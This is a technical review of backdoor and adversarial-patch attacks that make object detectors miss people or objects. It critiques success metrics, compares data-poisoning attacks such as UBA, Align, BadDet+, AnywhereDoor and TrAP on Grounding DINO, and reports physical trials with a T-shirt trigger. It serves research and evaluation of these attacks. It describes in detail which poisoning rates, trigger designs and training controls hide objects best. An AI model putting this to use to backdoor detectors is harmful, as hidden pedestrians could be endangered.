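Yang and colleagues' first patches came to look like faces, and the detector reported the patches as faces. On the easy pictures, one such patch cut recall to 2.7%, but precision also fell to 2.7%. That patch would not help someone avoid an alarm that reacts to any detected face. A later patch let the detector find more of the real faces, with a recall of 20.6%, but kept precision at 98.2%. Yang and colleagues therefore judge an attack by recall at a threshold that keeps precision high, and also require that the detector not report the patch itself.

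Averaging AP over stricter IoU thresholds also penalizes misplaced boxes. A box with an IoU of 0.67 counts as a match at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65, but not at the six from 0.70 to 0.95. If all 90 boxes shifted from a perfect fit to an IoU of 0.67, AP at an IoU of 0.5 would stay at 0.90, but AP averaged from 0.5 to 0.95 would fall to 0.36.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) uses this average as its measure and puts the patch on each person with a probability of only one half. A patch that hid everyone who carried it and affected nobody else would therefore still leave AP at about half its clean value. In the invented test, AP would again be 0.45, the same as when everyone is still detected but has a phantom box.

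### mAP on triggered images

Mean average precision (mAP) has all these problems and one more, because it averages over classes. Chan and colleagues scored their triggered pictures of people against the original annotations. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without the trigger and the second is with it.

| Detector and pictures | AP for people | mAP | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
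| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 56.8 → 11.2 | 36.9 → 36.1 | 80.0% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 75.3 → 32.1 | 53.9 → 53.5 | 57.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 76.6 → 27.1 | 76.7 → 74.5 | 67.3% |
| YOLOv3, PASCAL VOC | 76.8 → 51.0 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 55.3% |

In the first row, four fifths of the people disappeared, but mAP fell by less than one point. mAP is an average over classes, so a loss of 45.6 points in one of COCO's 80 classes lowers it by only 45.6/80, or 0.57 points. It moved somewhat more on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes. An operator who watched only mAP would probably mistake such a small change for noise.

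The score also depends on which annotations the evaluator uses. Chan and colleagues report a second mAP for the same triggered pictures, scored against the attacker's altered annotations, which omit the people. A high value on this second mAP means that the attack worked, and Faster R-CNN on COCO scored 36.5. A reader who sees "mAP on poisoned images" has to check which of the two scores a paper reports.

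For untargeted attacks, mAP can mislead in the other direction. Dunnett and colleagues retested UBA, the earlier attack that shrinks annotated boxes to zero size, and compared it with their own BadDet+. UBA's original evaluation relied on mAP, and a low value on triggered pictures was supposed to show that objects had disappeared.

| Attack and detector | mAP on triggered images | Objects not detected |
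|---|---|---|
| UBA, Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35% |
| UBA, FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65% |
| UBA, DINO | 0.19 | 97.88% |
| BadDet+, Faster R-CNN | 0.07 | 98.46% |
| BadDet+, FCOS | 0.26 | 96.95% |
| BadDet+, DINO | 0.86 | 97.59% |

All six mAP values are close to zero, but UBA hid fewer than half of the objects from Faster R-CNN and fewer than a third from FCOS. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the rest of the mAP loss to duplicate boxes and to phantom boxes near the objects.

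The FCOS result is stronger evidence of the trigger's effect. UBA had already damaged the Faster R-CNN detector badly, with mAP on pictures without a trigger at 20.41, compared with 37.0 for the clean model, so the trigger caused only part of the fall to 3.75. The FCOS detector still scored 37.59 without the trigger, close to the clean model's 39.2, so the trigger caused nearly all of the fall to 4.89, while more than 70% of the objects stayed visible.

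Despite these problems, mAP remains common in work on patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier patch methods, of which eight used mAP and five used only mAP. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still uses mAP as the primary measure for digital tests.

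Some papers turn mAP into a success rate. Guesmi and colleagues report a 93.46% success rate against a small version of YOLOv3, where mAP under attack was 6.54, and 82.28% against YOLOv7, where it was 17.72. Both rates are 100 minus mAP, so neither is a percentage of people or pictures.

### Whole images and video frames

Success can also be counted by image instead of by object. Liu and colleagues count a targeted disappearance attack as successful on an image only if the detector misses every object of the chosen class, and a global attack only if it misses every object in the image. Cao and colleagues count an image as a success if the detector misses even one pedestrian, on the grounds that one missed pedestrian is enough to be dangerous.

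These rules can give very different results for the same detector. Suppose that every picture contains four pedestrians and that the detector misses each one independently with a probability of 0.73. All four vanish in 0.73^4, or 28%, of the pictures, while at least one vanishes in 1 − 0.27^4, or more than 99%. Both figures also depend on the number of pedestrians in each picture, which has nothing to do with the trigger.

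In video, the usual measure is the share of frames in which the attack works:

per-frame success rate = frames in which the detector misses the object / frames that show the object with the trigger

Na and colleagues used 150 consecutive frames for each object. Cheng and colleagues took 36 frames from each of three people's videos, giving 108 images for each condition. These images carry less information than pictures of 108 different people would, because neighbouring frames look alike and an attack tends to have the same result on them.

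A per-frame success rate also doesn't show the order of the misses. Suppose a camera films a pedestrian for 100 frames at 30 frames per second, and the detector finds the pedestrian in 27 of them. If those 27 frames are evenly spread, the detector never loses the pedestrian for more than about a tenth of a second, and tracking software could easily bridge the gaps. If they all come at the end, the detector misses the pedestrian for the first 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 34 metres. The attack's per-frame success rate is 73% in both cases. Whether the car would fail to brake depends on the whole vehicle, so it can't be determined from detection counts alone.

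Pooling results from different views can also hide how much the success rate varies between them. Cheng and colleagues printed Thys and colleagues' patch on a poster and measured success rates of 12% at 1.5 metres, 59% at 3 metres and zero at 4.5 metres. The average over all their conditions was about 13%. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose reporting a patch's "operational envelope", the set of viewing angles, distances and camera settings at which it works. They rebuild a real scene as a three-dimensional model, place the patch in it and render the scene from many viewpoints.

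Their own validation illustrates the problem with averages. Pasting a distorted patch into flat pictures gave success rates that were 93.54% consistent with real photographs overall, but for close views from the side, this method could predict a high success rate where the physical patch almost never worked. The three-dimensional model was 99.30% consistent and avoided this error.

A last mistake in video tests is to confuse how often the patch is visible when the detector misses the person with how often the detector misses the person when the patch is visible. Only the second measures how often the patch coincides with a miss. Guesmi and colleagues filmed a person in a patterned T-shirt and report the first, with the patch visible in 92.01% of the cases in which the detector missed the person. Suppose that a patch is visible in 900 of 1,000 frames, and that the detector misses the person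 in 90 of those and in 10 of the other 100. The patch is visible in 90% of the misses, even though the detector misses the person 10% of the time whether or not the patch is visible.

### Settings that change the result

**IoU threshold.** A stricter IoU threshold can only add misses. If the detector returns a box around the top 90 pixels of a pedestrian 200 pixels tall, the IoU is 0.45 and the usual rule counts the pedestrian as missed. Cao and colleagues object that a car would still slow down for such a box, and they show images where mAP is almost zero even though the detector has not completely missed anyone. They count a pedestrian as vanished only if no box overlaps the pedestrian at all. This rule suits an empty road better than a crowd, where a box around one person often overlaps the next, so the rule may not count someone the detector did miss.

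Cheng and colleagues use a much looser per-frame rule, which counts a frame as a success if the confidence or the IoU is below 0.5. They acknowledge that their patch sometimes produces "person" boxes in the wrong place, and those frames also count as successes under this rule.

Dunnett and colleagues varied the IoU threshold for BadDet+ and found stable results up to 0.8. They tested misclassification, where the attacker needs a well-placed box with the wrong label, so their results do not show how much disappearance rates would change with the threshold.

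**Confidence threshold.** Chan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, but more than 80% of the boxes that vanished in their experiments scored below 0.15, so most would also have vanished at a much lower threshold. A plot of recall against the threshold, with and without the trigger, would show how much a result depends on this setting.

**Trigger size.** Dunnett and colleagues retested Align, an earlier backdoor attack that uses a fixed-size trigger in training. Its success rate on Faster R-CNN was 61.81% when they tested with the same fixed size and 38.23% when they scaled the trigger to the size of each object. When they trained with triggers of random sizes instead, the two rates were almost equal, at 61.63% and 61.93%. Size also affects patches. When Yang and colleagues shrank their best patch to 60% of its original scale, recall on the easy faces rose from 20.6% to 62.5%, compared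 with 73.4% without a patch.

Rules about size can also remove objects from the test. Dunnett and colleagues make the trigger a tenth of the object's shorter side and leave out any object whose trigger would be smaller than 4 pixels. Their success rates therefore don't cover objects whose shorter side is under 40 pixels, which would include many distant pedestrians. They also cap the trigger at 24 pixels, so it covers proportionally less of any object whose shorter side exceeds 240 pixels.

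Chan and colleagues put a trigger on every person in the picture, while Dunnett and colleagues make a separate copy of the picture for each object and put the trigger on that object only. With triggers everywhere, one person's trigger may affect the detection of a neighbour, and no object of the attacked class is left without a trigger for comparison. Testing one object at a time lets the evaluator count how many neighbours are still detected. Without that count, a trigger that made the detector miss every object in the picture would get the same score as one that hid a single pedestrian.

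**Relabelled objects.** Under the test "original class not detected", the 73 misses include any pedestrian the detector has relabelled. If 9 of them still have a well-placed box labelled "bicycle", only 64 have disappeared. Patches can also cause relabelling. When Thys and colleagues optimised a patch to lower the "person" score, the detector tended to report another class, in one case a teddy bear. The true detection rate doesn't distinguish relabelled objects from those that have disappeared, so the evaluator has to look for any box on the object, whatever its label.

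### What a sound report should state

A good report gives counts as well as a percentage. For the invented test, it could include that the detector found 90 of 100 pedestrians without the trigger and 27 with it, that all 27 were among the 90, and that 9 of the 73 missed pedestrians still had a box with another label. It would also include that a clean model, tested on the same pictures, found 90 without the trigger and 86 with it. A reader can use these counts to calculate all three success rates and subtract the effect of occlusion.

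The report should also give the confidence and IoU thresholds and say whether they were fixed before the attack. It should describe the trigger's size and position, any excluded objects, and how many objects in each picture carried the trigger. Recall for unmarked neighbours shows whether the effect is confined to the marked object. Accuracy on clean pictures, which AP and mAP can measure, shows whether the backdoor has damaged the detector in general. For video, the report should give results by distance and angle, and the longest unbroken run of missed frames.

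With 63 new misses among 90 pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from roughly 60% to 79%, even if every pedestrian is independent of the others. With a sample this size, a rival attack that scored 75% would not clearly be better.

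## Digital experiments with planted triggers

Researchers run most experiments on planted triggers entirely on digital images. They train a detector on tampered data, paste the trigger into test pictures by overwriting pixels, and compare the detector's output with and without it. The two versions of each picture are otherwise identical, so any difference in the output comes from the trigger. The share of marked objects that disappear from the output ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending largely on what the attacker controls and which detector the victim trains.

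### Deleting or shrinking the labels

Chan and colleagues planted a chessboard trigger by adding it to people in 20% of the training images and deleting those people's labels. The chessboard was half-transparent, 29 by 29 pixels, and placed on the top-left corner of each person's box. It hid 55.3% to 80.0% of people from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 models trained on these images, compared with under 5% from clean models.

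The same team also planted a trigger that makes a detector report a person where there is none. That attack needed only 10% of the images and a trigger 9 pixels wide, and it still worked more than 95% of the time. According to Chan and colleagues, making a detector miss a person is harder because it has to learn to let a small pattern outweigh everything else that identifies the person, whereas reporting a false one only requires memorising the pattern.

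The trigger's design and position had little effect. A watermelon, a sun and a Poké Ball worked about as well as the chessboard. When Chan and colleagues moved the trigger from the corner to a random place inside the box, the success rate for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC went from 67.3% to 67.8%. The choice of class mattered more. The rate for sheep was only 37.2%, probably because the dataset contains so few sheep that the attacker could poison only 1% of the images.

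To imitate a developer who downloads a general-purpose detector and adapts it, Chan and colleagues also took detectors trained on poisoned COCO images and trained them further on clean PASCAL VOC images. The trigger still hid 63.0% of people from Faster R-CNN and 50.9% from YOLOv3, compared with 80.0% and 57.4% on COCO before the extra training. Because the test images also differed, these drops do not measure exactly how much of the backdoor the extra training removed. The success rate of misclassification backdoors fell much further in the same test, from around 60% to about 18%.

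Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, extended the idea to objects of any class. Their attack, which Dunnett and colleagues call UBA, puts a white patch covering 1% of the box in the centre of randomly chosen objects, and sets the width and height of the annotated box to zero. Luo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, and argue that a human inspector would not be suspicious because annotators often overlook objects in crowded pictures. But a short script could find boxes of zero size, so the argument better suits boxes that are missing altogether.

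The experiments covered Faster R-CNN, Sparse R-CNN (which starts from a small set of learned proposals) and TOOD, a one-stage detector. The table gives mAP on COCO.

| Detector | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 13.5 |

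The patch lowers a clean model's mAP by 2 to 4 points and a backdoored model's by 26 to 31, so occlusion explains little of the backdoored model's drop. But phantom and duplicate boxes also lower mAP, and Luo and colleagues did not count how many objects vanished.

### Leaving the labels alone

An attacker who deletes labels leaves evidence, since anyone who compares the picture with its annotations can see that a person is missing from the annotations. The attack in *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023, not the team behind DePatch) keeps every annotation correct. Dunnett and colleagues call this attack Align.

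The attacker scatters several copies of the trigger over the background of a training image, avoiding every annotated box. The detector trains normally and learns that regions with this pattern contain no object. If the pattern later appears on a car or a person, the detector treats that region as background too. The attack therefore works on any class, even though no object in the training data carried the trigger. Cheng and colleagues checked this explanation by mapping the scores inside two backdoored detectors. On an object with the trigger, objectness scores dropped sharply in both YOLOv3 and the region proposal network of Faster R-CNN.

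Their main tests on COCO used five squares of random noise per image.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Success rate | Success rate on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% |

Clean mAP fell by less than one point in every case. In the Faster R-CNN and DETR experiments, the attacker altered every training image, which is realistic only if the victim gets the whole dataset from one source.

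The success rates also describe large objects only. Cheng and colleagues tested objects that the detector found without the trigger and whose sides were at least five times as long as the trigger's. Their standard trigger was 30 pixels wide, so an object had to be at least 150 pixels wide and tall, which would exclude a pedestrian far down the road.

Align's success rate on YOLOv3 was already very high after one pass through the training data, while a trigger that creates objects took slightly longer to learn. Chan and colleagues found the reverse, but the detector learns something different in each attack. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the detector easily associates their noise pattern with background because it resembles simple background textures such as brick or calm water. In the attack of Chan and colleagues, the detector has to learn that people marked with the trigger do not count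 as people.

### When the attacker runs the training

An attacker who trains the detector can optimise directly for disappearance. *Detector Collapse*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes one such attack, Blinding, which is meant to hide every object in an image. It leaves the annotations unchanged and builds that goal into the training loss. A single trigger, one eighth of the image's width and one eighth of its height, is intended to work anywhere in the image.

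| Detector and pictures | Clean model, trigger | Blinding, trigger | Clean model, no trigger | Blinding, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 33.2 | 6.6 | 37.4 | 36.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 46.6 | 11.1 | 49.8 | 48.2 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 32.6 | 8.5 | 35.3 | 34.1 |
| YOLOv5, PASCAL VOC | 50.3 | 13.5 | 52.7 | 50.1 |

These are again mAP values. Zhang and colleagues infer that the detector misses most objects, but they don't report how many it misses. Their inference is plausible because Blinding also discourages spurious boxes.

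They also report that Blinding beats UBA and a clean-label attack, which left mAP at 16.6 and 29.3 for Faster R-CNN on COCO. The comparison favours Blinding because each test picture had one trigger in a random place, while the rival attacks are designed to hide only an object that carries the trigger. A rival attack could therefore work as intended and still leave most of the picture's objects in the detector's output.

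*Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) replaced the visible patch with a change too faint to notice. A second network, trained alongside the detector, computes a slightly different change for each picture and applies it only inside the boxes of the objects to hide. Shin limited the change to 0.02 per pixel for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

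If a marked person stands partly in front of an unmarked one, some of the trigger falls inside the second person's box, so training teaches the detector both to respond to the trigger and to ignore it. Shin therefore marks every box that overlaps a marked one, and repeats this until no marked box overlaps an unmarked one. As a result, the training data has no examples that teach the detector to miss one person in a tight group while detecting the others.

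On PASCAL VOC, the success rates were 98.3% for Faster R-CNN, 99.44% for YOLOv3 and 99.87% for YOLOv5, counted among objects that the detector found without the trigger. Clean mAP fell by at most 1.23 points. The trigger is too faint to hide objects by occlusion, but it might make even a detector without a backdoor miss them, because a network computed it to suppress detections. Shin's main results do not include a clean model as a control.

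All these attackers choose their goal before training. Lu and colleagues built AnywhereDoor so that the attacker can choose it later, for example by hiding only buses in one video and every object in the next. Planting a separate trigger for each goal they wanted to support would require K² − K + 4 triggers for a detector with K classes, which is 384 for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and 6,324 for the 80 classes of COCO. They found that simple planted triggers work well for a single goal but become much less successful as the number of goals grows.

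AnywhereDoor instead describes every goal with two lists, one of classes to remove and one of classes to add. To turn people into bottles, the attacker removes "person" and adds "bottle". A generator network turns each list into a small pattern, adds the two patterns together and tiles the sum across the image, so that a detector examining only part of the image still receives whole copies. The detector has to learn K + 1 removal patterns, K + 1 addition patterns and how they combine. Lu and colleagues also choose the poisoned images so that enough of them train the detector to miss common classes such as "person", because these were the hardest to hide.

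| Detector | VOC, all objects | VOC, one class | COCO, all objects | COCO, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 97.5% | 86.2% | 97.1% | 54.1% |
| DETR | 96.6% | 91.1% | 94.9% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 54.7% |

Hiding every object is easier than hiding one class and leaving the others detectable, particularly with 80 classes to tell apart. The one-class figures are averages over all the classes, so they do not show how well the attack hides people or cars. The detectors were also fairly weak. Before the attack, DETR had an mAP of 25.2 on COCO, compared with 39.9 for the DETR that Cheng and colleagues trained. A weak detector tends to assign lower confidence scores, which leaves a trigger less to overcome, so a well-trained detector might be harder to fool.

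### One test for several attacks

The success rates so far come from different triggers, detectors and ways of counting, so they shouldn't be used to rank the attacks. Dunnett and colleagues retrained several untargeted attacks and tested them all under the same rules, with a blue square as the trigger.

They added two variants of their own. UBA Box deletes the annotation of a marked object, as Chan and colleagues do, but does so for any class. Align Random scatters background triggers of many sizes. These attacks and the originals need only poisoned data. BadDet+ also needs control of training, because it adds a penalty to the loss.

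The table shows the results on COCO. The first number is the success rate in per cent, and the number in brackets is mAP on clean pictures.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (39.2) | (37.0) | (50.4) |
| UBA | 28.65 (37.59) | 44.36 (20.41) | 97.89 (41.58) |
| UBA Box | 35.13 (37.34) | 39.65 (36.55) | 97.43 (38.01) |
| Align | 33.36 (35.27) | 38.23 (35.69) | 32.16 (44.09) |
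| Align Random | 55.24 (35.52) | 61.94 (35.06) | 79.92 (38.49) |
| BadDet+ | 96.95 (37.99) | 98.46 (36.07) | 97.60 (44.43) |

On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, BadDet+ far outperforms every attack that relies on poisoned data. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning is an unreliable way to plant a disappearance attack. In an appendix, they make the stronger claim that "data poisoning alone is not enough".

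The DINO results contradict the stronger statement. UBA and UBA Box each hid more than 97% of the objects without any control of the training, about the same as BadDet+, which does control it. That control helped preserve clean accuracy, with an mAP of 44.43 for BadDet+ compared with 41.58 for UBA and 38.01 for UBA Box, but all three detectors fell well short of the clean model's 50.4.

Results on the digital traffic signs support the same conclusion. The next table gives the success rate with triggers in fixed positions first, then the rate with triggers in random positions. Morph is an earlier attack that pastes extra marked objects into empty parts of the training pictures.

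| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBA | 61.91 / 32.79 | 4.04 / 0.00 | 27.99 / 8.08 | 65.32 / 22.63 |
| UBA Box | 59.02 / 27.51 | 4.21 / 3.93 | 94.40 / 87.22 | 65.05 / 17.32 |
| Morph | 13.21 / 7.44 | 12.89 / 4.21 | 64.29 / 57.44 | 54.37 / 49.51 |
| BadDet+ | 93.77 / 83.68 | 94.90 / 89.38 | 97.75 / 92.31 | 92.95 / 87.08 |

UBA Box again came close to BadDet+ on DINO, and here it lowered clean mAP less. Clean mAP was 56.29 with fixed triggers and 56.01 with random ones, compared with 53.19 and 54.32 for BadDet+. An attacker who knew the victim would train DINO could do very well with poisoned data alone.

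These attacks can still fairly be called unreliable when the attacker does not know which detector the victim will use. UBA Box hid 94.40% of the signs from DINO but only 4.21% from Faster R-CNN. Results can also depend on whether the attacker deletes a box or shrinks it to zero size. The choice made little difference against DINO on COCO, but on traffic signs with fixed triggers, the success rate was 94.40% for deleted boxes and 27.99% for shrunken ones.

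Dunnett and colleagues do not explain why DINO is so easy to poison. One possible reason is that DINO makes fairly few predictions per image, so a deleted object is less likely to be outweighed by real background than in a detector with many thousands of candidates. This would fit the UBA Box results on both datasets, but not UBA's failure on traffic signs. Nobody has isolated the effect.

The comparison has other limits:

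- It covers only untargeted attacks. The targeted attack of Chan and colleagues hid 80.0% of people from Faster R-CNN with poisoned data alone, perhaps because one common class gives the detector many similar examples to learn from. The failure of UBA Box on Faster R-CNN does not show that the targeted version fails too.
- The poisoning rates were unequal. BadDet+ had 50% of the images poisoned, while the other attacks used what Dunnett and colleagues took to be their original settings. They give 25% for UBA, but Luo and colleagues used 5%. The higher rate might help explain why UBA cut Faster R-CNN's clean mAP to 20.41, when the original experiment left it at 36.9.
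- The objects were smaller than in the original tests of Align. Dunnett and colleagues included objects 40 pixels across, and Cheng and colleagues set the minimum at 150. The two teams therefore measured Align on different objects, and its lower success rate in the retest does not show that the original figure was wrong.

### Poisoning rate, trigger size and colour

Cheng and colleagues give the clearest figures on how much data an attacker has to alter. They trained YOLOv3 on COCO, which has about 118,000 training images, and varied the share of images with triggers in the background.

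| Images poisoned | Approximate number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,180 | 43.9% |
| 5% | 5,900 | 92.6% |
| 10% | 11,800 | 93.5% |
| 20% | 23,600 | 91.9% |
| 50% | 59,000 | 93.1% |
| 100% | 118,000 | 99.5% |

Almost all the gain comes between 1% and 5%. Beyond that, the attacker has to alter many more pictures for little benefit, at least with this detector and large objects.

The poisoning rate affects other attacks differently. On traffic signs, BadDet+ becomes steadily more successful as the rate rises from 1% to 30%, and its success peaks somewhere between 30% and 75%. With UBA and UBA Box, a higher rate hides more signs but also makes the detector worse on clean pictures, and on FCOS neither attack matches BadDet+ at any poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues found that the rate only slightly affected Detector Collapse, probably because their loss directly trains the detector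 to fail on triggered images.

Papers also define the poisoning rate differently. In BadDet+ it is the share of images with one marked object, in UBA it is the share of eligible objects that are marked, and in Morph it is the chance of pasting a marked object into each empty grid cell. When images show crowded street scenes, marking 5% of the objects affects far more than 5% of the images.

Chan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that larger triggers generally work better. Size seems to matter little in the tests of Cheng and colleagues, where triggers 10, 20 and 30 pixels wide had success rates of 97.9%, 97.7% and 99.5%. But Cheng and colleagues poisoned all the training images for this comparison, which left little room for improvement. The three rates also describe different sets of objects, because their rule about object size meant that the smallest trigger was tested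 on objects at least 50 pixels across and the largest only on objects at least 150 pixels across.

Dunnett and colleagues tested BadDet+ on traffic signs with triggers of different colours, placed at random positions. Their usual blue square hid 83.68% of the signs from FCOS, while green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares hid between 93.04% and 96.27%. Blue was also the weakest on DINO, at 92.31% compared with at least 95.49% for the other colours. The gap of 9 to 13 points on FCOS is about as large as the gap between fixed and random positions, although Dunnett and colleagues describe the effect of appearance as minimal. Their main experiments used blue, so the results may understate how effective BadDet+ can be.

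### Detectors prompted with text

A conventional detector has a fixed list of classes, while an open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO takes a text prompt with the picture, for example "cat. dog. horse.", and looks for whatever the prompt names. An attacker would struggle to poison the huge collections of images and text that developers use to train it, so Raj and Arora attacked a later step.

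In Raj and Arora's scenario, a customer has a few hundred annotated pictures and hires someone to adapt Grounding DINO to them. The contractor uses prompt tuning, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of extra inputs. Their attack, TrAP, adds such inputs to both the image side and the text side and trains them together with the trigger pattern. It adjusts about 0.2 million parameters, compared with at least 21 million for the ordinary fine-tuning they tested. The trigger starts at a fifth of the object's width and height and shrinks to a tenth for the last five of 15 training rounds, because a small trigger is hard to learn from the start.

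The usual success rate is nearly worthless here, and Raj and Arora call it insufficient on its own. TrAP scores 100% on five small datasets and 90% on a sixth, but the baseline that tunes only the text side scores 100% on all six, even though its AP hardly falls on any of them when the trigger appears. The baseline's high AP for buses means that it still ranks them above most other things, so its boxes probably score below the 0.5 confidence threshold even without the trigger.

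AP with and without the trigger is more informative. The table gives averages over three runs of TrAP on Grounding DINO.

| Dataset | Validation images | AP without trigger | AP with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 250 | 83.47 | 6.83 |
| Aquarium | 127 | 51.37 | 3.60 |
| Shellfish | 116 | 58.37 | 6.93 |
| Thermal | 41 | 63.93 | 24.63 |
| Aerial drone | 15 | 39.80 | 35.15 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 80.37 | 26.33 |

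Raj and Arora count an attack as successful if the trigger at least halves AP and the tuned detector beats the original on clean pictures. TrAP meets both conditions on every dataset except the aerial one. The evidence is good for the three largest datasets but weak for the others. On the five mushroom pictures, AP with the trigger had a standard deviation of 20.22 across runs. On the same pictures, the trigger raised AP from 61.73 to 78.93 for the text-only baseline.

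The case for tuning both the text and image sides is weaker for disappearance than for misclassification. Tuning only the image side passes on four of the six datasets, and it lowers AP with the trigger further than TrAP does on vehicles (to 3.90) and shellfish (to 3.53). On GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector, text-only tuning, image-only tuning and TrAP each pass on four datasets. A simpler method than TrAP may therefore be enough to make objects vanish.

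Trigger size made little difference on the vehicle pictures. A trigger half as wide and tall as the object left an AP of 2.3, and one a twentieth as wide and tall left an AP of 5.9.

### From pasted triggers to real ones

A pasted trigger gives the detector almost the same pixels during testing as during training. A camera would record a printed trigger at an angle, in changing light and with some blur, and at a distance the trigger might be only a few pixels wide. Digital experiments can therefore show that a detector has learned to respond to a pattern, and they allow fair comparisons between attacks, but they cannot show how often the pattern would work in front of a camera.

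Some triggers have no obvious physical form. Shin's faint changes depend on the exact picture, so an attacker would have to add them after the picture was taken, as with AnywhereDoor's tiled pattern. Cheng and colleagues trained a detector on poisoned COCO images and tested it on unfamiliar driving scenes from BDD100K, where the trigger hid 97.5% of the objects tested. The trigger was still an exact digital copy, so this result only partly shows how well the attack would work in the physical world.

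Luo and colleagues printed their patch, stuck it on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. Sparse R-CNN missed the objects with the patch in the examples they show, but they report no success rate.

Zhang and colleagues compared printed patterns with a real basketball as triggers for a YOLOv5 detector trained on COCO. They filmed the triggers from five angles between 15° and 165° and at five distances between 1 and 5 metres, taking 100 consecutive frames in each position. To train the detector to respond to the ball, they used an image-generating model to add slightly different basketballs to the training pictures. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded.

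| Trigger | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed chessboard, by angle | 16.62 | 67.45 | 93.08 | 65.59 | 15.40 |
| Real basketball, by angle | 58.45 | 84.96 | 91.53 | 86.32 | 60.03 |
| Printed chessboard, by distance | 54.09 | 82.79 | 31.72 | 4.86 | 0.00 |
| Real basketball, by distance | 53.69 | 96.01 | 98.01 | 86.67 | 40.50 |

The chessboard works well from the middle angle, poorly from the sides, and not at all at the last distance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the basketball's better results to the varied training pictures. Its shape probably helps too, since a ball looks much the same from every side, while a flat print looks narrower as the camera moves around it. A printed picture of a basketball, used with ordinary training, averaged 47.87% across the angles, compared with 76.26% for the real ball, but the two tests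 differed in training as well as shape.

These rates are weak evidence about disappearance in particular, because Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the physical tests used Blinding or Sponge, a second attack in *Detector Collapse* that floods the output with false boxes. Most of the percentages also cannot come from a single run of 100 frames, because they are not whole numbers.

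## Physical trials of planted triggers

Several teams have tested planted triggers in front of a camera, using items anyone can buy, such as a T-shirt, a sticky note or an umbrella. The share of objects that the detectors missed ranged from under 1% to 100%. It seems to depend mainly on the detector and on whether the training pictures showed the real trigger or a pasted substitute.

### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

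*Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on the front as the trigger. The team bought the shirt online for about $3.50. Three volunteers wore it on camera, along with black and yellow shirts of the same design. The team took 502 training pictures from these videos and drew a box around everyone except whoever wore the blue shirt. Boxing the people in black and yellow trained the detector not to treat the bear alone as the trigger. The team added the pictures to about 14,000 ordinary ones from PASCAL VOC, so the poisoned share was a little over 3%.

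*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the same 19 videos. It repeats the main figures, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. The team filmed each video in a single shot with a phone in the scene, did not edit the footage, and used wearers who did not appear in the training pictures. In 18 videos the wearer shows the bear to the camera. In the remaining video, a control, the wearer walks away from the camera. The table gives the average percentage of frames in which each detector missed the wearer. CenterNet is a one-stage detector without anchors.

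| Setting (number of videos) | Distance | Light | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms (3) | 1–2 m | Normal indoor | 90.50 | 94.74 | 100 |
| Corridor (1) | Up to 5 m | Indoor, partly backlit | 98.11 | 100 | 91.37 |
| Camera circling the wearer (1) | Up to 1 m | Normal indoor | 100 | 99.76 | 100 |
| Open ground (5) | Up to 7 m | Daylight | 99.29 | 99.39 | 98.37 |
| Car park entrance (3) | Up to 8 m | Dark to daylight | 100 | 100 | 100 |
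| Basketball court (3) | 1–10 m | Bright sun | 100 | 99.11 | 100 |
| Crowded canteen (2) | Under 4 m | Poor indoor | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Distance made no visible difference up to 10 metres, but only because Ma and colleagues had added 50 training pictures taken in poor light or from farther away. With the original 502 pictures alone, YOLOv3's average rate outside the canteen was 85.88%, and the rate in two of the basketball court videos was only 72.11% and 58.17%. The added pictures raised the average to 97.88%. If the team chose them after seeing where the detector failed on these same videos, the later figures are somewhat inflated.

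The effect of light is harder to judge because YOLOv3's two lowest rates, 88.63% and 82.87%, come from indoor videos in which the wearer was also turning round. Ma and colleagues attribute the better results outdoors to daylight. YOLOv4's lowest rate, 87.35%, fits that explanation better because it comes from an indoor video in which the wearer faced the camera.

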